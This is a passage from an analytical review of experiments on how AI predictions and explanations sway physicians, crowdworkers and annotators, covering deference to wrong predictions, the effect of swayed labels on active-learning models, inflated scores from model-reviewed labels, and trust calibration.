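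In the preprint's regression, people with 10 to 20 years of medical experience were less often deferential than those with one to three years, but people with more than 20 years were not clearly different from the one-to-three-year group. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account for the public from the lead author's department, goes further than this result and states that physicians' resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience".

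Xu and colleagues' study does not establish that physicians are better off without explanations, although Zewe wrote in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's news article about the study, that clinicians did best when they saw only the prediction. Their accuracy did rise most with this basic display, by 25.8 points, against 21.6 with heat maps, 21.0 with similar images and 17.7 with written explanations. But the 8.1-point difference between the basic display and written explanations was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues give a p-value of 0.268 in the text and 0.205 in a supplementary table, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a 20.7-point disadvantage for written explanations to a 4.4-point advantage. If a correct answer anywhere in the physician's three diagnoses counts, heat maps did best, with a gain of 48.8 points against 45.0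 for the basic display.

Written explanations may also have made physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 when physicians worked without AI (p = 0.018 for the difference). Among lay people, written explanations made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the model was wrong.

There is also some evidence that a bad model can affect doctors. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Groh and colleagues in which primary care physicians were less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. This gap shrank when they used an AI tool that was right 84% of the time and grew when they used one that was right 47% of the time. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians may adopt more wrong predictions as a model gets less accurate, especially in difficult cases. That would be a problem for active learning, where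 the first models are poor and the queries are hard.

### Weak performers and deference

Before they saw the AI's advice, deferential lay participants were less accurate than other lay participants (65.8% against 72.5%). Among physicians, the gap was about 19 points. Xu and colleagues concluded that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. This resembles the interaction with task knowledge that Ghai and colleagues reported.

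Part of this link comes from the definition of deference. Lay participants counted as deferential if they misjudged both of the images that the model got wrong. Someone who ignored the model and was right 70% of the time would miss both with a probability of 0.3², or 9%, and someone who was right half the time would do so with a probability of 25%. A physician who ignored the model and was right 11.5% of the time would miss two such cases with a probability of 0.885², or 78%. People who know little will therefore often be counted as deferential even if they ignore the model.

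The same problem weakens the comparison with medical students. Physicians who know more will correctly answer more of the cases the model got wrong, whether or not they are better at resisting its advice. A better measure would be how often people gave up a correct answer after seeing a wrong prediction.

People may also defer more when they see the AI's advice before giving their own answer. Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 points higher on average when the advice came first, but the increase was not significant for any display (p-values from 0.067 to 0.170). Physicians showed the largest increase, 19 points, with written explanations. Columbia DBMI describes clinicians who saw the advice first as "noticeably more likely to defer". However, final accuracy was practically the same in either order, differing by half a point for lay people (p = 0.65) and two points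 for physicians (p = 0.57). The argument for letting people answer first therefore has to be that it reduces deference, since final answers were not clearly better.

### Explanations that helped experts

Radiologists seem to have benefited from detailed explanations in another experiment from 2026. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 20 patient cases each to 101 American radiologists, who had nearly 14 years of medical experience on average. Each case had a short description and at least one scan, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis.

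One group worked without AI. The other groups received advice from GPT-4 as a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with comments on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI, 7.2 points higher than those who saw the short answer (p = 0.040), and 9.7 points higher than those who saw the list (p = 0.004).

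Some of this advantage could have come from better advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step, 15 when it gave a short answer, and 13 when it gave a list, counting only the first diagnosis. One more correct case could raise the accuracy of a radiologist who follows the advice by up to five percentage points. When Spitzer and colleagues controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct, the step-by-step group still did better than the short-answer group (p = 0.016). But on the cases that GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three, they found no significant benefit from step-by-step reasoning, and the list group scored highest. The advantage over the short answer was also no longer significant when they controlled for the radiologists' backgrounds (p = 0.081).

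The short answer averaged 63 words, and the published example mentions the findings that support the diagnosis. The experiment therefore compares brief reasons with detailed ones and does not test whether radiologists need reasons at all.

Spitzer and colleagues think that step-by-step reasoning helped because radiologists could use it to catch GPT-4's errors, but the rates at which radiologists followed its advice only partly support this. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists with step-by-step reasoning adopted its diagnosis 30% of the time. Those with the short answer did so 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. The step-by-step group was no better at rejecting errors, but it was more willing to accept correct diagnoses, at 91% to 94% compared with 81% to 90%.

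By contrast, when the list's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still gave that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, even though the right answer was further down the list in three of the seven cases. The way an AI system presents its advice can evidently mislead specialists with more than a decade of experience. The experiment had no novices, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

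Dermatologists also improved slightly with explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 magnified images of melanomas and nevi, first with only a classifier's prediction and later with an explanation as well. Each explanation named a visual feature that dermatologists use for diagnosis and marked it on the image. To produce these explanations, the researchers trained the classifier partly on images that dermatologists had annotated with their own reasons.

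Average accuracy, with melanomas and nevi weighted equally, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), or less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Everyone saw the explanations in the second round, on the same images as in the first, so practice may account for some of the gain. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors remember little of the medical images they have seen, but practice with the task could help even a doctor who remembered none of them.

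The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eyes. When shown explanations, dermatologists paused their gaze on the screen about 23 times per image if they disagreed with the model and about 17 times if they agreed. The pattern was similar without explanations. This suggests that dermatologists looked harder when they doubted a prediction, perhaps because they were checking it against their own knowledge. Eye tracking does not measure what someone is thinking, though, and difficult images may have caused both the disagreement and the extra looking.

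### Earlier experiments on knowledge and explanations

While the medical studies compare different kinds of people, Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared different kinds of task. One was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, which participants felt they knew something about. The other was to predict which trees covered a piece of land, which participants felt they knew little about. Wang and Yin tested whether each of four types of explanation improved people's understanding of the model, helped them recognize its uncertainty, and supported calibrated trust.

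In the forest task, many of the explanations did none of these things. In the reoffending task, the most successful type of explanation showed how much each feature contributed to a prediction, similar to the bars in the income experiment. This is fairly close to the result of Ghai and colleagues. However, the tasks differed in more than familiarity, and people who feel they understand crime may not be good at predicting it.

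Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) found a split between experts and novices in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*. Their participants reviewed the output of an image classifier that explained its answers. The classifier was equally accurate for everyone, but some participants saw its errors at the beginning and others at the end. Novices relied on it too much because they didn't know enough to detect the errors. Knowledgeable participants could detect them, but those who saw errors early formed a bad impression and continued to trust the classifier less. Those who saw correct answers first adjusted their trust as they went.

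Active learning typically produces the less favorable order, since a model makes most of its basic errors early. Knowledgeable annotators might therefore keep distrusting a model after it improves. Wrong predictions would mislead them less often, but they might also reject more correct ones.

Explanations can also be wrong when the prediction is right. A system might identify a bird correctly but point to a marking that the species does not have. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, with 136 participants who identified bird species. Incorrect explanations and participants' expertise both influenced how participants relied on the AI and how well they performed with it. This suggests that people with task knowledge might reject a correct prediction because they recognize that its explanation is wrong. Ghai and colleagues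 found no sign of this among their annotators, but their experiment was too small to rule it out.

### Knowing the task and knowing AI

Researchers often use "expertise" for both task knowledge and AI knowledge. Task knowledge helps a person judge whether a diagnosis is plausible, while AI knowledge helps them understand how a system produced it and when such systems fail. A dermatologist may recognize a melanoma but wrongly assume that GPT-4V's text describes the features the classifier used. A software engineer may know that this assumption is wrong but be unable to tell a melanoma from a harmless mole.

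Xu and colleagues included a score for "human-AI collaboration experience" in their regressions. The questionnaire asked whether people trusted AI systems, thought them reliable, were suspicious of their output or expected them to do harm, so the score measures attitudes towards AI rather than knowledge of how it works. Lay people with higher scores were more accurate (p = 0.002), but this may only mean that trusting a model improves accuracy when the model is right on ten images out of twelve.

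Spitzer and colleagues came closer to separating the two kinds of expertise. They divided the radiologists by self-rated IT skills and, separately, by years of radiology experience. The step-by-step group tended to do well in every subgroup, so neither kind of expertise clearly changed which format worked best. But IT skills are only a rough measure of AI knowledge, and each subgroup had only about a dozen radiologists per condition.

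Measures of task knowledge also vary. Chanda and colleagues found no relation between a dermatologist's years of experience and the benefit from explanations (correlation −0.08, p = 0.55). The group's earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that more experienced dermatologists benefited more. That study measured experience by how regularly dermatologists used dermoscopy (examining skin under magnification) and whether they did research on it. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the different measures might explain the different results. Years of practice are an indirect measure of skill at a particular task, since a doctor with 15 years of practice may have spent little of that time examining moles.

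Physicians and lay people differ in task knowledge, but also in education, motivation and familiarity with medical images, any of which could affect how they respond to an explanation. The practice trials in the income experiment measured task knowledge more directly than a job title can, and Ghai and colleagues recorded AI experience separately.

How much AI knowledge matters may depend on the kind of model. Ma (2024), in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey written in 2022, found that most experiments had used simple models and that few had tested explanations of complex ones on non-experts. With logistic regression, an annotator who understands the base chance can read the chart more or less correctly. Explanations of neural networks are often approximations, which Ma warns may not be faithful to the model. An annotator who knows the task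 can tell whether the reasons are plausible, but would need some knowledge of AI to think of asking whether the model actually used them.

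## What do labels swayed by the model do to its training?

When an annotator accepts a wrong prediction, the program stores it in the labeled set as a correct answer. With logistic regression, it is easy to calculate what that does to the model. The program compares the label, y, with the predicted probability, p, counting high income as y = 1 and low income as y = 0. One step of gradient descent, a standard way of fitting such a model, then changes each coefficient as follows:

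change = learning rate × (y − p) × input

The learning rate is a small number that sets the step size, and the input is the person's value for the feature.

In the income example, the model gave a 0.45 probability of high income and so predicted low income. Suppose the person really earns more than $80,000. If the annotator accepts the prediction, y − p is −0.45, whereas the right label would have made it +0.55. The coefficients change by y − p times the inputs and the learning rate, so a wrong label on an uncertain case moves the model about as far in the wrong direction as the right label would have moved it in the right one.

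If the learning rate is 0.1 and the four features and the constant each have an input of 1, the wrong label lowers this person's predicted probability of high income from 0.45 to 0.40. The right label would have raised it to 0.52, enough to change the model's prediction to high income.

When the model is confident, the main harm of a wrong agreement is a missed correction. At p = 0.05, accepting "low" moves the coefficients by only 0.05 units, while rejecting it would have moved them by 0.95. On uncertain cases, which are the ones uncertainty sampling selects, nearly half of the harm is movement in the wrong direction.

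Ghai and colleagues refitted the whole model after every answer instead of taking a single step, but each labeled example still pulls on the coefficients in proportion to y − p. The fit is complete when these pulls balance, apart from a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. The wrong label stays in the training set and pulls on every later fit. If other labels raise p for this person to 0.9, the wrong label pulls back with a strength of 0.9, twice its original pull.

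### Random errors and repeated errors

Wrong labels do less damage when the errors go in different directions. Suppose 100 people have identical census details, and 60 of them earn more than $80,000. The best prediction for all of them is "high", but the model predicts "low". Two annotators each label all 100 people, and each makes 18 mistakes. The first makes them at random, while the second makes them only by accepting the model's "low" for people who earn more than $80,000.

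| | Random errors | Errors that follow the model |
|---|---|---|
| High earners labeled "low" | 11 | 18 |
| Low earners labeled "high" | 7 | 0 |
| Total labeled "high" | 56 | 42 |
| Prediction the model learns | High | Low |

The annotators are equally accurate, but only the first one corrects the model. The first annotator's random errors move the share of "high" labels closer to half without crossing it, because mistakes about high earners and mistakes about low earners partly cancel. The second annotator's mistakes all match the model's existing prediction.

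The second annotator accepted "low" for 30% of the high earners. If the model had first predicted "high", an annotator who deferred equally often would have labeled 12 of the 40 low earners "high", and the model would have kept the right prediction. The result depends partly on the model's first prediction, which in the income experiment was based on the records of two people. If the model first predicted "low", a more deferential annotator would push the share of "high" labels further below half and make the model more certain of "low" for this group. Uncertainty sampling would then select fewer of the group's members, leaving fewer chances to correct the mistake.

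Earlier work cited in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found that annotators' errors were more systematic when they corrected a program's suggestions and more random when they worked alone. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that language models labeling text without human help also make errors that lean in particular directions, and that a good overall accuracy score can hide this. An annotator who defers to such a model will make errors that lean the same way.

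Unaided people's errors are not entirely random either. Most comments from Ghai and colleagues' prediction-only group were about the person's job. If annotators all give too much weight to occupation, their mistakes will also be biased in the same direction, and a model's prediction might correct some of them.

### Did the models in the income experiment suffer?

Ghai and colleagues set aside a quarter of the census records to test each model. The test answers came from the census, so annotators' mistakes could not affect them.

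| Stage | Condition | Model accuracy after 20 labels | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Labels-only | 67.0% | +13.7 |
| Early | Prediction-only | 64.2% | +11.7 |
| Early | Explanation | 64.0% | +11.8 |
| Late | Labels-only | 80.4% | +0.1 |
| Late | Prediction-only | 80.8% | +0.2 |
| Late | Explanation | 80.3% | −0.2 |

Early models improved far more than late ones (p < 0.001), but the conditions did not differ significantly. Adding explanations to the predictions made practically no difference to the early gains. The labels-only group was about two points ahead of the other two, which fits its slightly more accurate labels. However, its lead over the predictions-only group disappears on the F1 score, where the early gains were 0.104 for labels only, 0.105 for predictions only and 0.093 for predictions with explanations.

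The models also learned a good deal from poor labels. More than a third of the early labels were wrong, yet the gains were within the 10-to-20-point range that the researchers had expected based on a simulation with perfect labels.

The experiment was too small to rule out harm. Suppose the gains within each group had a standard deviation of 5 points. With 12 people per group, a difference would then need to be about 6 points, half the early models' total gain, to have a good chance of reaching significance. The observed two-point gap between the explanation and labels-only groups would be compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 points to a benefit of about 2.

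Comparing averages is also a poor way to look for this harm, because opposite effects on workers with high and low task knowledge could cancel out. The regressions allowed the effect to differ with task knowledge and showed no such difference in the models' accuracy, but with so few people they could easily have missed one.

The errors had little time to accumulate over 20 queries. In the late stage, the 20 new labels joined 202 existing ones and made up 9% of the labeled set. About nine of the new labels were wrong, or 4% of the set, which is too few to do much damage to a model whose other labels are all correct. The experiment never trained a model on hundreds of swayed labels, which a real project would have after a few days' work. If wrong agreements shape the model's next predictions, and those predictions lead to more wrong agreements, the effect might take much longer than 20 rounds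 to appear.

In Ghai and colleagues' study, workers' ratings of the model's explanations did not help distinguish the wrong predictions they had accepted, which are the errors most worth removing or giving less weight in training. Workers in the explanation condition rated explanations higher on average when the model's prediction was right (p < 0.01), but among the predictions they had accepted, the study found no such difference between right and wrong ones.

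### When people review a language model's labels

Many annotators now check labels proposed by a large language model. This is not active learning, since the language model usually doesn't learn from each correction, but other models may later learn from the reviewed labels. The most detailed experiment on such reviewing comes from Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, with 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations. (A preprint counts 410 annotators.)

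The main task used 200 excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccination in New York. Five crowdworkers read each excerpt and chose from 20 labels, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. A control group worked without help. Other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, shown as a list of tags, as a list that named AI as the source, or as highlights already on the form. None of these groups saw reasons for the suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with another language model, Llama 3.1, and with conversations from Boston.

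Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions took longer than the control group, with group averages of 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54. Some of the extra time may have gone to answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were, which only the assisted groups were asked. Suggestions do seem to save time in some projects. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators labeling emotions in short texts took about 50% longer without the model's labels.

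Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggested labels felt more confident in their answers and adopted most of the suggestions. Between 81% and 87% of the suggested labels were chosen by a majority of the five annotators, compared with 40% in the control group, which did not see them.

One label marked people who had based their vaccination decision on data. The control group applied it to four excerpts, but the annotators who saw GPT-4's tags applied it to 19. A researcher who relied on the second group's labels would conclude that this motive was fairly common in the community, and a model trained on them would learn to apply the label more often.

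Part of the shift could be an improvement, since people who must consider 20 labels will overlook some that apply. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labeled texts by what they reveal about the speaker, an expert reviewed texts chosen for disagreement over their labels and found that the original annotators had often missed about half of the cases where a label applied. The language model had caught some of the missed cases. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert answers to compare with, and many of their labels are matters of interpretation, so their experiment cannot show which set of labels was better.

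### Inflated scores

Reviewed labels cause a separate problem when researchers use them to test the model that suggested them. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's and Llama's labels twice, changing only the answer key. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. For one label, about trust in community organizations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

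Reviewed labels can inflate a model's score even if reviewing makes the labels more accurate. Suppose a model labels 100 items as "yes" or "no" and gets 70 right. Reviewers accept those 70, correct 15 of the 30 errors and miss the other 15. The labels are now 85% right, but the model also scores 85% when tested against them, instead of 70%, because the labels still contain 15 of its mistakes. A better model that got 80 items right, including the 15 the reviewers missed, would score only 65%.

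Active learning teams often decide when to stop by watching accuracy on held-back data. If annotators saw the model's predictions while labeling that data, the model would look more accurate than it is, and the team might stop too soon.

Agreement between annotators doesn't reveal the problem either. When the form already had GPT-4's proposed label highlighted, all five annotators chose that label 38% of the time, compared with 8% in the control group. Researchers normally treat high agreement as a sign of reliable labels, but here it rose because everyone had seen the same suggestions.

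### Which errors do reviewers miss?

Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports, a task with definite answers. Each person saw ten tables, each with a value presented as the AI's answer but no explanation, and judged whether the value was correct. The researchers had prepared the values themselves and modeled the wrong ones on errors that language models had made in earlier work.

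Beck and colleagues randomly varied whether the values in the first three tables were all right or all wrong, whether people had to type in the correct value when they rejected one, and whether they could earn a bonus for accuracy. They then measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

Neither the bonus nor the first three values made a clear difference. People who had to supply a correct value rejected fewer values, both wrong and correct. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66% (p = 0.028), but this difference disappeared in a regression that included the annotators' characteristics. The income task had only two possible answers, so rejecting one gave the other with no extra work. With dozens of possible labels, annotators would have to find the right one, and some might accept a doubtful prediction to avoid the effort.

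The type of error mattered much more. Reviewers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. In another table, the value was correct, but recognizing this required knowing two ways to report emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of people judged it correctly.

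This resembles the role of task knowledge in the income experiment, although nobody in this study saw an explanation. A language model that misunderstands a rule will probably break it in many tables. If most reviewers miss the error each time, the same mistake will recur in the reviewed data and will not cancel out in training.

People who viewed AI and automation more favorably missed more errors and were less accurate. Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes a week before the task but could not assign them at random, so something else about skeptical people may explain why they did better. Because everyone saw a suggested value, the experiment also cannot show how well people would have done without one.

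### Do reasons make the effect stronger?

These two large experiments showed annotators suggestions without reasons, so they cannot show what explanations add. *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels*, a smaller 2024 study from Megagon Labs, tested this directly by showing annotators no model output, a language model's label alone, or the label with the model's explanation. The study was part of work on a system in which a second program picks out the labels most likely to be wrong and people redo them, so its cases were probably harder than average, as in active learning.

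In one task, annotators judged how two sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and were most accurate when they saw both the label and the explanation. In the other task, identifying the position a text takes on an issue, the three groups did not differ significantly. When the language model was right, more help made annotators more accurate. When it was wrong, seeing its label made them less accurate, and adding the explanation made no further difference. This suggests that the label itself causes the harm, whereas in the study of skin images, written reasons seemed to increase lay people's losses.

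Two studies from 2026 come close to the same comparison. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 crowdworkers to classify short news items as left, center or right. The workers answered once alone and again after seeing GPT-4's label with an explanation, so the researchers could see who changed their answer. Half of the workers saw a one-sentence explanation, and the rest saw three points. The odds of switching answers were about three times higher with the longer explanation. Workers also became more confident after seeing GPT-4's label, whether or not it matched the reference label, which was the political rating of the item's publisher.

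No group saw the label without an explanation, so the study compares longer explanations with shorter ones. GPT-4 also produced the two kinds of explanation separately, and it classified 8 of the 60 articles differently between them. Wang and colleagues therefore describe the threefold difference as an association with the detailed version as a whole, not as the effect of detail alone. Some of the switches may also have been sensible, since people can have good reasons to change their political reading of an article.

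In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw the prediction first and the explanation afterwards. When the prediction was wrong, 33.67% of their answers were right before they saw the explanation, and the same share were right after it. When the prediction was right, the share of right answers fell slightly, from 64.81% to 62.04%. The study was small, and its confidence intervals include sizable effects in either direction. Participants had also already responded to the prediction before they saw the explanation. A chart shown with the prediction, as in the income experiment, might influence them more.

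## Can explanations calibrate trust in a model that is still learning?

Annotators who accept some wrong predictions do less harm if they know the model is not ready for use, because they can keep labeling or warn whoever plans to deploy it. Ghai and colleagues predicted that workers who saw explanations would adjust their trust to the model's stage of training. The results supported this prediction, but not their prediction about task knowledge.

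### How workers rated the two models

After 20 queries with each model, workers filled in a questionnaire about the model they had just taught. Eight items measured how far they would trust it in its intended job, sorting a company's customers by income. Four covered beliefs about the model's capability, predictability, integrity and benevolence. The benevolence item read "Using predictions made by the system will harm customers' interest", so agreeing with it lowered the score. The other four covered intentions, such as relying on the system for the task. Workers answered each item on a scale from 1 to 5.

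The answers to the eight items were consistent (Cronbach's alpha was 0.89 out of a maximum of 1), so they probably reflect a single attitude. Consistency can't show whether that attitude is trust or a general liking for the system.

| Condition | Trust in early model | Trust in late model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels-only | 3.14 | 3.00 | −0.14 |
| Prediction-only | 2.80 (3.83 in the thesis) | 2.71 | −0.09 |
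| Explanation | 2.42 | 2.99 | +0.57 |

Trust rose by 0.57 points in the explanation group and fell by 0.14 in the labels-only group. The difference between these changes, 0.71, nearly matches the interaction coefficient Ghai and colleagues reported (0.70, standard error 0.31, p = 0.03). An average rise of 0.57 is equivalent to a worker moving four or five of the eight answers up by one step. The 95% confidence interval for the coefficient runs from about 0.1 to 1.3, so the true effect could be tiny or very large.

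The table's value for early trust in the prediction-only group is uncertain. The first version of the paper gives 2.80, while Ghai's thesis, *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach*, gives 3.83. The other five values are identical. If 3.83 were right, trust in that group would have fallen by 1.12 points between the stages, twice as much as it rose in the explanation group. The difference between that fall and the change in the labels-only group would be about three standard errors from zero. The researchers are unlikely to have left such a fall out of their results, so 3.83 is probably a misprint.

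The workload scores also changed between versions, and this time so did the conclusion. The first version reports less mental effort in the explanation group than in the labels-only group, while the later version reports more. The numbers look as if someone reversed the scale. This doesn't directly affect the trust scores, but it is a reason to treat the survey results with some care.

### Which comparison matters?

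Ghai and colleagues used the labels-only group as the baseline for trust, which is an easy baseline to beat. Workers in that group never saw any output from the model they were rating. They saw only its queries and, after every ten, a message giving the percentage of their own answers that matched similar census cases, so their trust was unlikely to follow the model's quality.

Trust in the prediction-only group hardly changed between stages, so its gap to the explanation group is 0.66 points, nearly as large as the gap between the explanation and labels-only groups. But in the first version of the paper, this comparison was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). The averages are consistent with Ghai and colleagues' conclusion that predictions alone could not calibrate trust, though the evidence that the bars added something to the prediction is weaker than the headline coefficient suggests.

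Annoyance with the explanations might lead workers to give the model low marks for everything, including trust, but it would not explain why trust in the explanation group rose between the stages. Satisfaction was lower in that group, mainly among people with a low need for cognition (p = 0.05 for the interaction), but it was practically the same after both models (3.31 and 3.35).

The trust result is also better supported than the results for task knowledge. The researchers had predicted it, it appears in both versions of their analysis, and every worker rated both models, which removes much of the noise from differences between people.

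However, rating two models may have been easier than the task annotators face in practice. Workers knew from the instructions that the models differed, which gave them a reason to look for a difference, and the models were 200 labels apart. An annotator on a real project sees one model change a little with each answer, and nobody tells them that it has improved. The experiment shows that people can tell a very immature model from a nearly finished one when they see both within half an hour, but it did not test whether they would notice the improvement as it happened.

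The ratings moved in the right direction, but the result doesn't show that anyone's trust reached the right level. When workers gave their ratings, the early models were right on about 64% of the held-back data and the late ones on about 80%. The explanation group gave the late models 2.99, the middle of the scale, but the questionnaire has no benchmark for what score a model with 80% accuracy deserves. Roughly three-quarters of the people in this dataset earn less than the threshold, so always answering "low" would be right almost as often as the late models, and a cautious rating may have been sensible.

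### Experience with AI

Ghai and colleagues also found that the effect of explanations on trust depended on experience with AI (coefficient 1.43, standard error 0.72, p = 0.05, compared with labels-only). People without such experience placed exceptionally high trust in the model when they saw none of its output, which the researchers called "blind" trust. With explanations, inexperienced workers trusted the model less, at a level the researchers judged appropriate.

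The coefficient means that the effect of explanations on trust was 1.43 points more positive for workers with AI experience than for those without. Averaged over both stages, trust was 0.37 points lower in the explanation group than in the labels-only group. If about 30% of each group lacked AI experience, explanations would have lowered trust by about 1.4 points among inexperienced workers and left it almost unchanged among the rest.

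That is a large effect on a five-point scale, but it comes from very few people. Workers rated their own knowledge of AI at one of four levels, which the researchers merged into "with" and "without" experience because few workers chose the higher levels. Eleven of the 36 workers said they had no knowledge of AI. If these eleven are the "without" group, there were only three or four per condition. The paper's error bar for inexperienced workers in the labels-only group is also wide, so two or three very trusting workers could account for most of the blind trust.

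The researchers also pooled results from the early and late models, and found that inexperienced people trusted models less when they saw explanations. Less trust is an improvement only where trust was too high, so evidence of calibration would require a larger drop for the early model than for the late one. The researchers did not report testing for this difference. The drop itself is plausible, because someone who has never seen a half-trained model may assume that a computer system works, and seeing a few odd charts would correct that assumption.

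### Did task knowledge affect trust?

Explanations seemed to mislead workers with low task knowledge into accepting wrong predictions, so it matters whether these workers also misjudged the model as a whole. Ghai and colleagues predicted that task knowledge would influence how explanations affected trust, among other outcomes, but they reported no such interaction for trust. Presumably they tested for one and dropped it as non-significant, as they did with other interactions.

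The experiment was far too small to show that explanations calibrate trust equally well for everyone. The interaction with AI experience had a standard error of 0.72, so it needed to reach about 1.4 points, more than a third of the scale's range, to be significant. The standard error for task knowledge is unknown, but if it was similar, the experiment could easily have missed a one-point difference between workers with high and low task knowledge.

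The regressions also could not test the most relevant question, whether trust followed the model's stage equally well among workers with more and less task knowledge. That would have required a three-way interaction between explanations, stage and task knowledge, but the researchers included only two-way interactions with condition. The two-way interaction with task knowledge tests whether explanations changed the two groups' trust by different amounts, averaged over the early and late models. If explanations made knowledgeable workers trust the early model one point less and the late model one point more, and had no effect on the others, the average effect would be zero in both groups and the regression would miss the difference.

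The paper reports separately that workers' task knowledge affected how often they agreed with the model's wrong predictions, and that their trust varied with the model's stage of training. It does not show that the workers who accepted the most errors were also the ones who correctly distrusted the early model.

### Trust in a model and reliance on its predictions

A group can have low trust in a model and still agree with it often. On average, the explanation group trusted the early models least of the three groups, yet its labels matched the models' predictions most often. Between the early and late models, the group's average trust rose while its agreement fell slightly.

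Annotators can reasonably accept a model's predictions while rating their trust in it as low, because the two measures capture different judgments. For each label, the annotator judges whether the model's answer is better than their own, whereas the trust rating depends on whether they think the model is good enough for a job. Suppose an annotator is right on 55% of cases and correctly believes that the model is right on 60%. They should accept the model's predictions, because this yields more correct labels. But if the company needs a model that is right 90% of the time, they should also say that it is not ready. An annotator with little task knowledge may be in this position for much of the training.

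The two judgments also draw on different evidence. An annotator must recognize that a prediction is wrong to reject it, but can come to distrust the model after noticing across 20 charts that something about its reasoning seems wrong, even without knowing which answers were affected.

Trust that tracks a model's accuracy perfectly may still be useless for judging individual predictions. For example, an annotator who cannot tell right predictions from wrong ones might accept 60% of the predictions of a model that is right 60% of the time, and 80% of those of a model that is right 80% of the time. The expected results for 100 predictions from each model are as follows.

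| | Model right on 60 of 100 | Model right on 80 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions accepted | 60 | 80 |
| Correct predictions accepted | 36 | 64 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 24 | 16 |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 16 | 4 |
| Labels that are right | 52 | 68 |

The annotator's overall acceptance rate matches each model's accuracy exactly. But with both models, the labels would have been more accurate if the annotator had accepted everything. To do better than that, an annotator has to know which predictions to accept, and a trust score for the whole model doesn't show which ones.

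### Confidence scores and explanations for single predictions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), three members of the team behind the income experiment, tested this kind of case-by-case trust in a separate study, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They used the same census data with the original $50,000 threshold and a fully trained model. Participants judged 40 people each. For each person, they gave their own answer, saw information from the model, then chose between their answer and the model's, so the researchers could see who switched.

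In the first of two experiments, the researchers divided 72 participants among eight conditions and showed half of them a confidence score, which was the number of times out of ten that the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores matched the model's real accuracy, and they selected equal numbers of cases from five confidence levels between 50% and 100%.

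The scores worked as intended. People who saw them switched to the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, and if anything less often when it was below 60%. Without the scores, people switched about equally often at every confidence level. The difference was significant (p < 0.001) and persisted when participants had to hand a case over to the model without seeing its prediction. Some participants learned that the model lacked marital status, the most important attribute, but this made no clear difference to how much they relied on the model. This was reasonable because the model was almost as accurate without it.

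In the second experiment, participants saw a bar chart of feature importance instead of a confidence score. The chart was much like the one in the active learning experiment. Zhang and colleagues thought it might reveal uncertainty, because no attribute would stand out when the model was unsure. But people who saw the chart switched about equally often at every level of confidence, and no more often than people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.66).

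Only nine people saw the explanations, and the researchers compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment. A comparison this small could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The contrast with confidence scores is more informative, because the scores had a clear effect in a group of the same size.

Bars convey uncertainty poorly partly because the reader has to add them up. In a logistic regression, bars of +2.1 and −2.2 give a probability of about 0.48, as do bars of +0.1 and −0.2. The model is equally unsure in both cases, but the larger bars make it look confident unless the reader notices that they sum to nearly zero. A confidence score gives the result of that sum directly.

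Better-calibrated trust did not make the final answers more accurate in either experiment. In the first, participants were right on 65% of cases by themselves and the model on 75%. People mostly agreed with the model already when it was confident, so switching to its answer could gain them little. When it was unsure, they had good reason to doubt it but no better answer of their own. Zhang and colleagues suggest that calibrated trust would help more if people knew things the model did not.

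This is a serious limitation for active learning, because with uncertainty sampling almost every query would come with a score of five or six out of ten. Such scores would be a useful warning against deferring to the model, but they would not help the annotator choose between queries and would give little indication of how well the model does on the rest of the data. A model trained on two examples also may not produce reliable confidence scores.

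### Do explanations make every answer more convincing?

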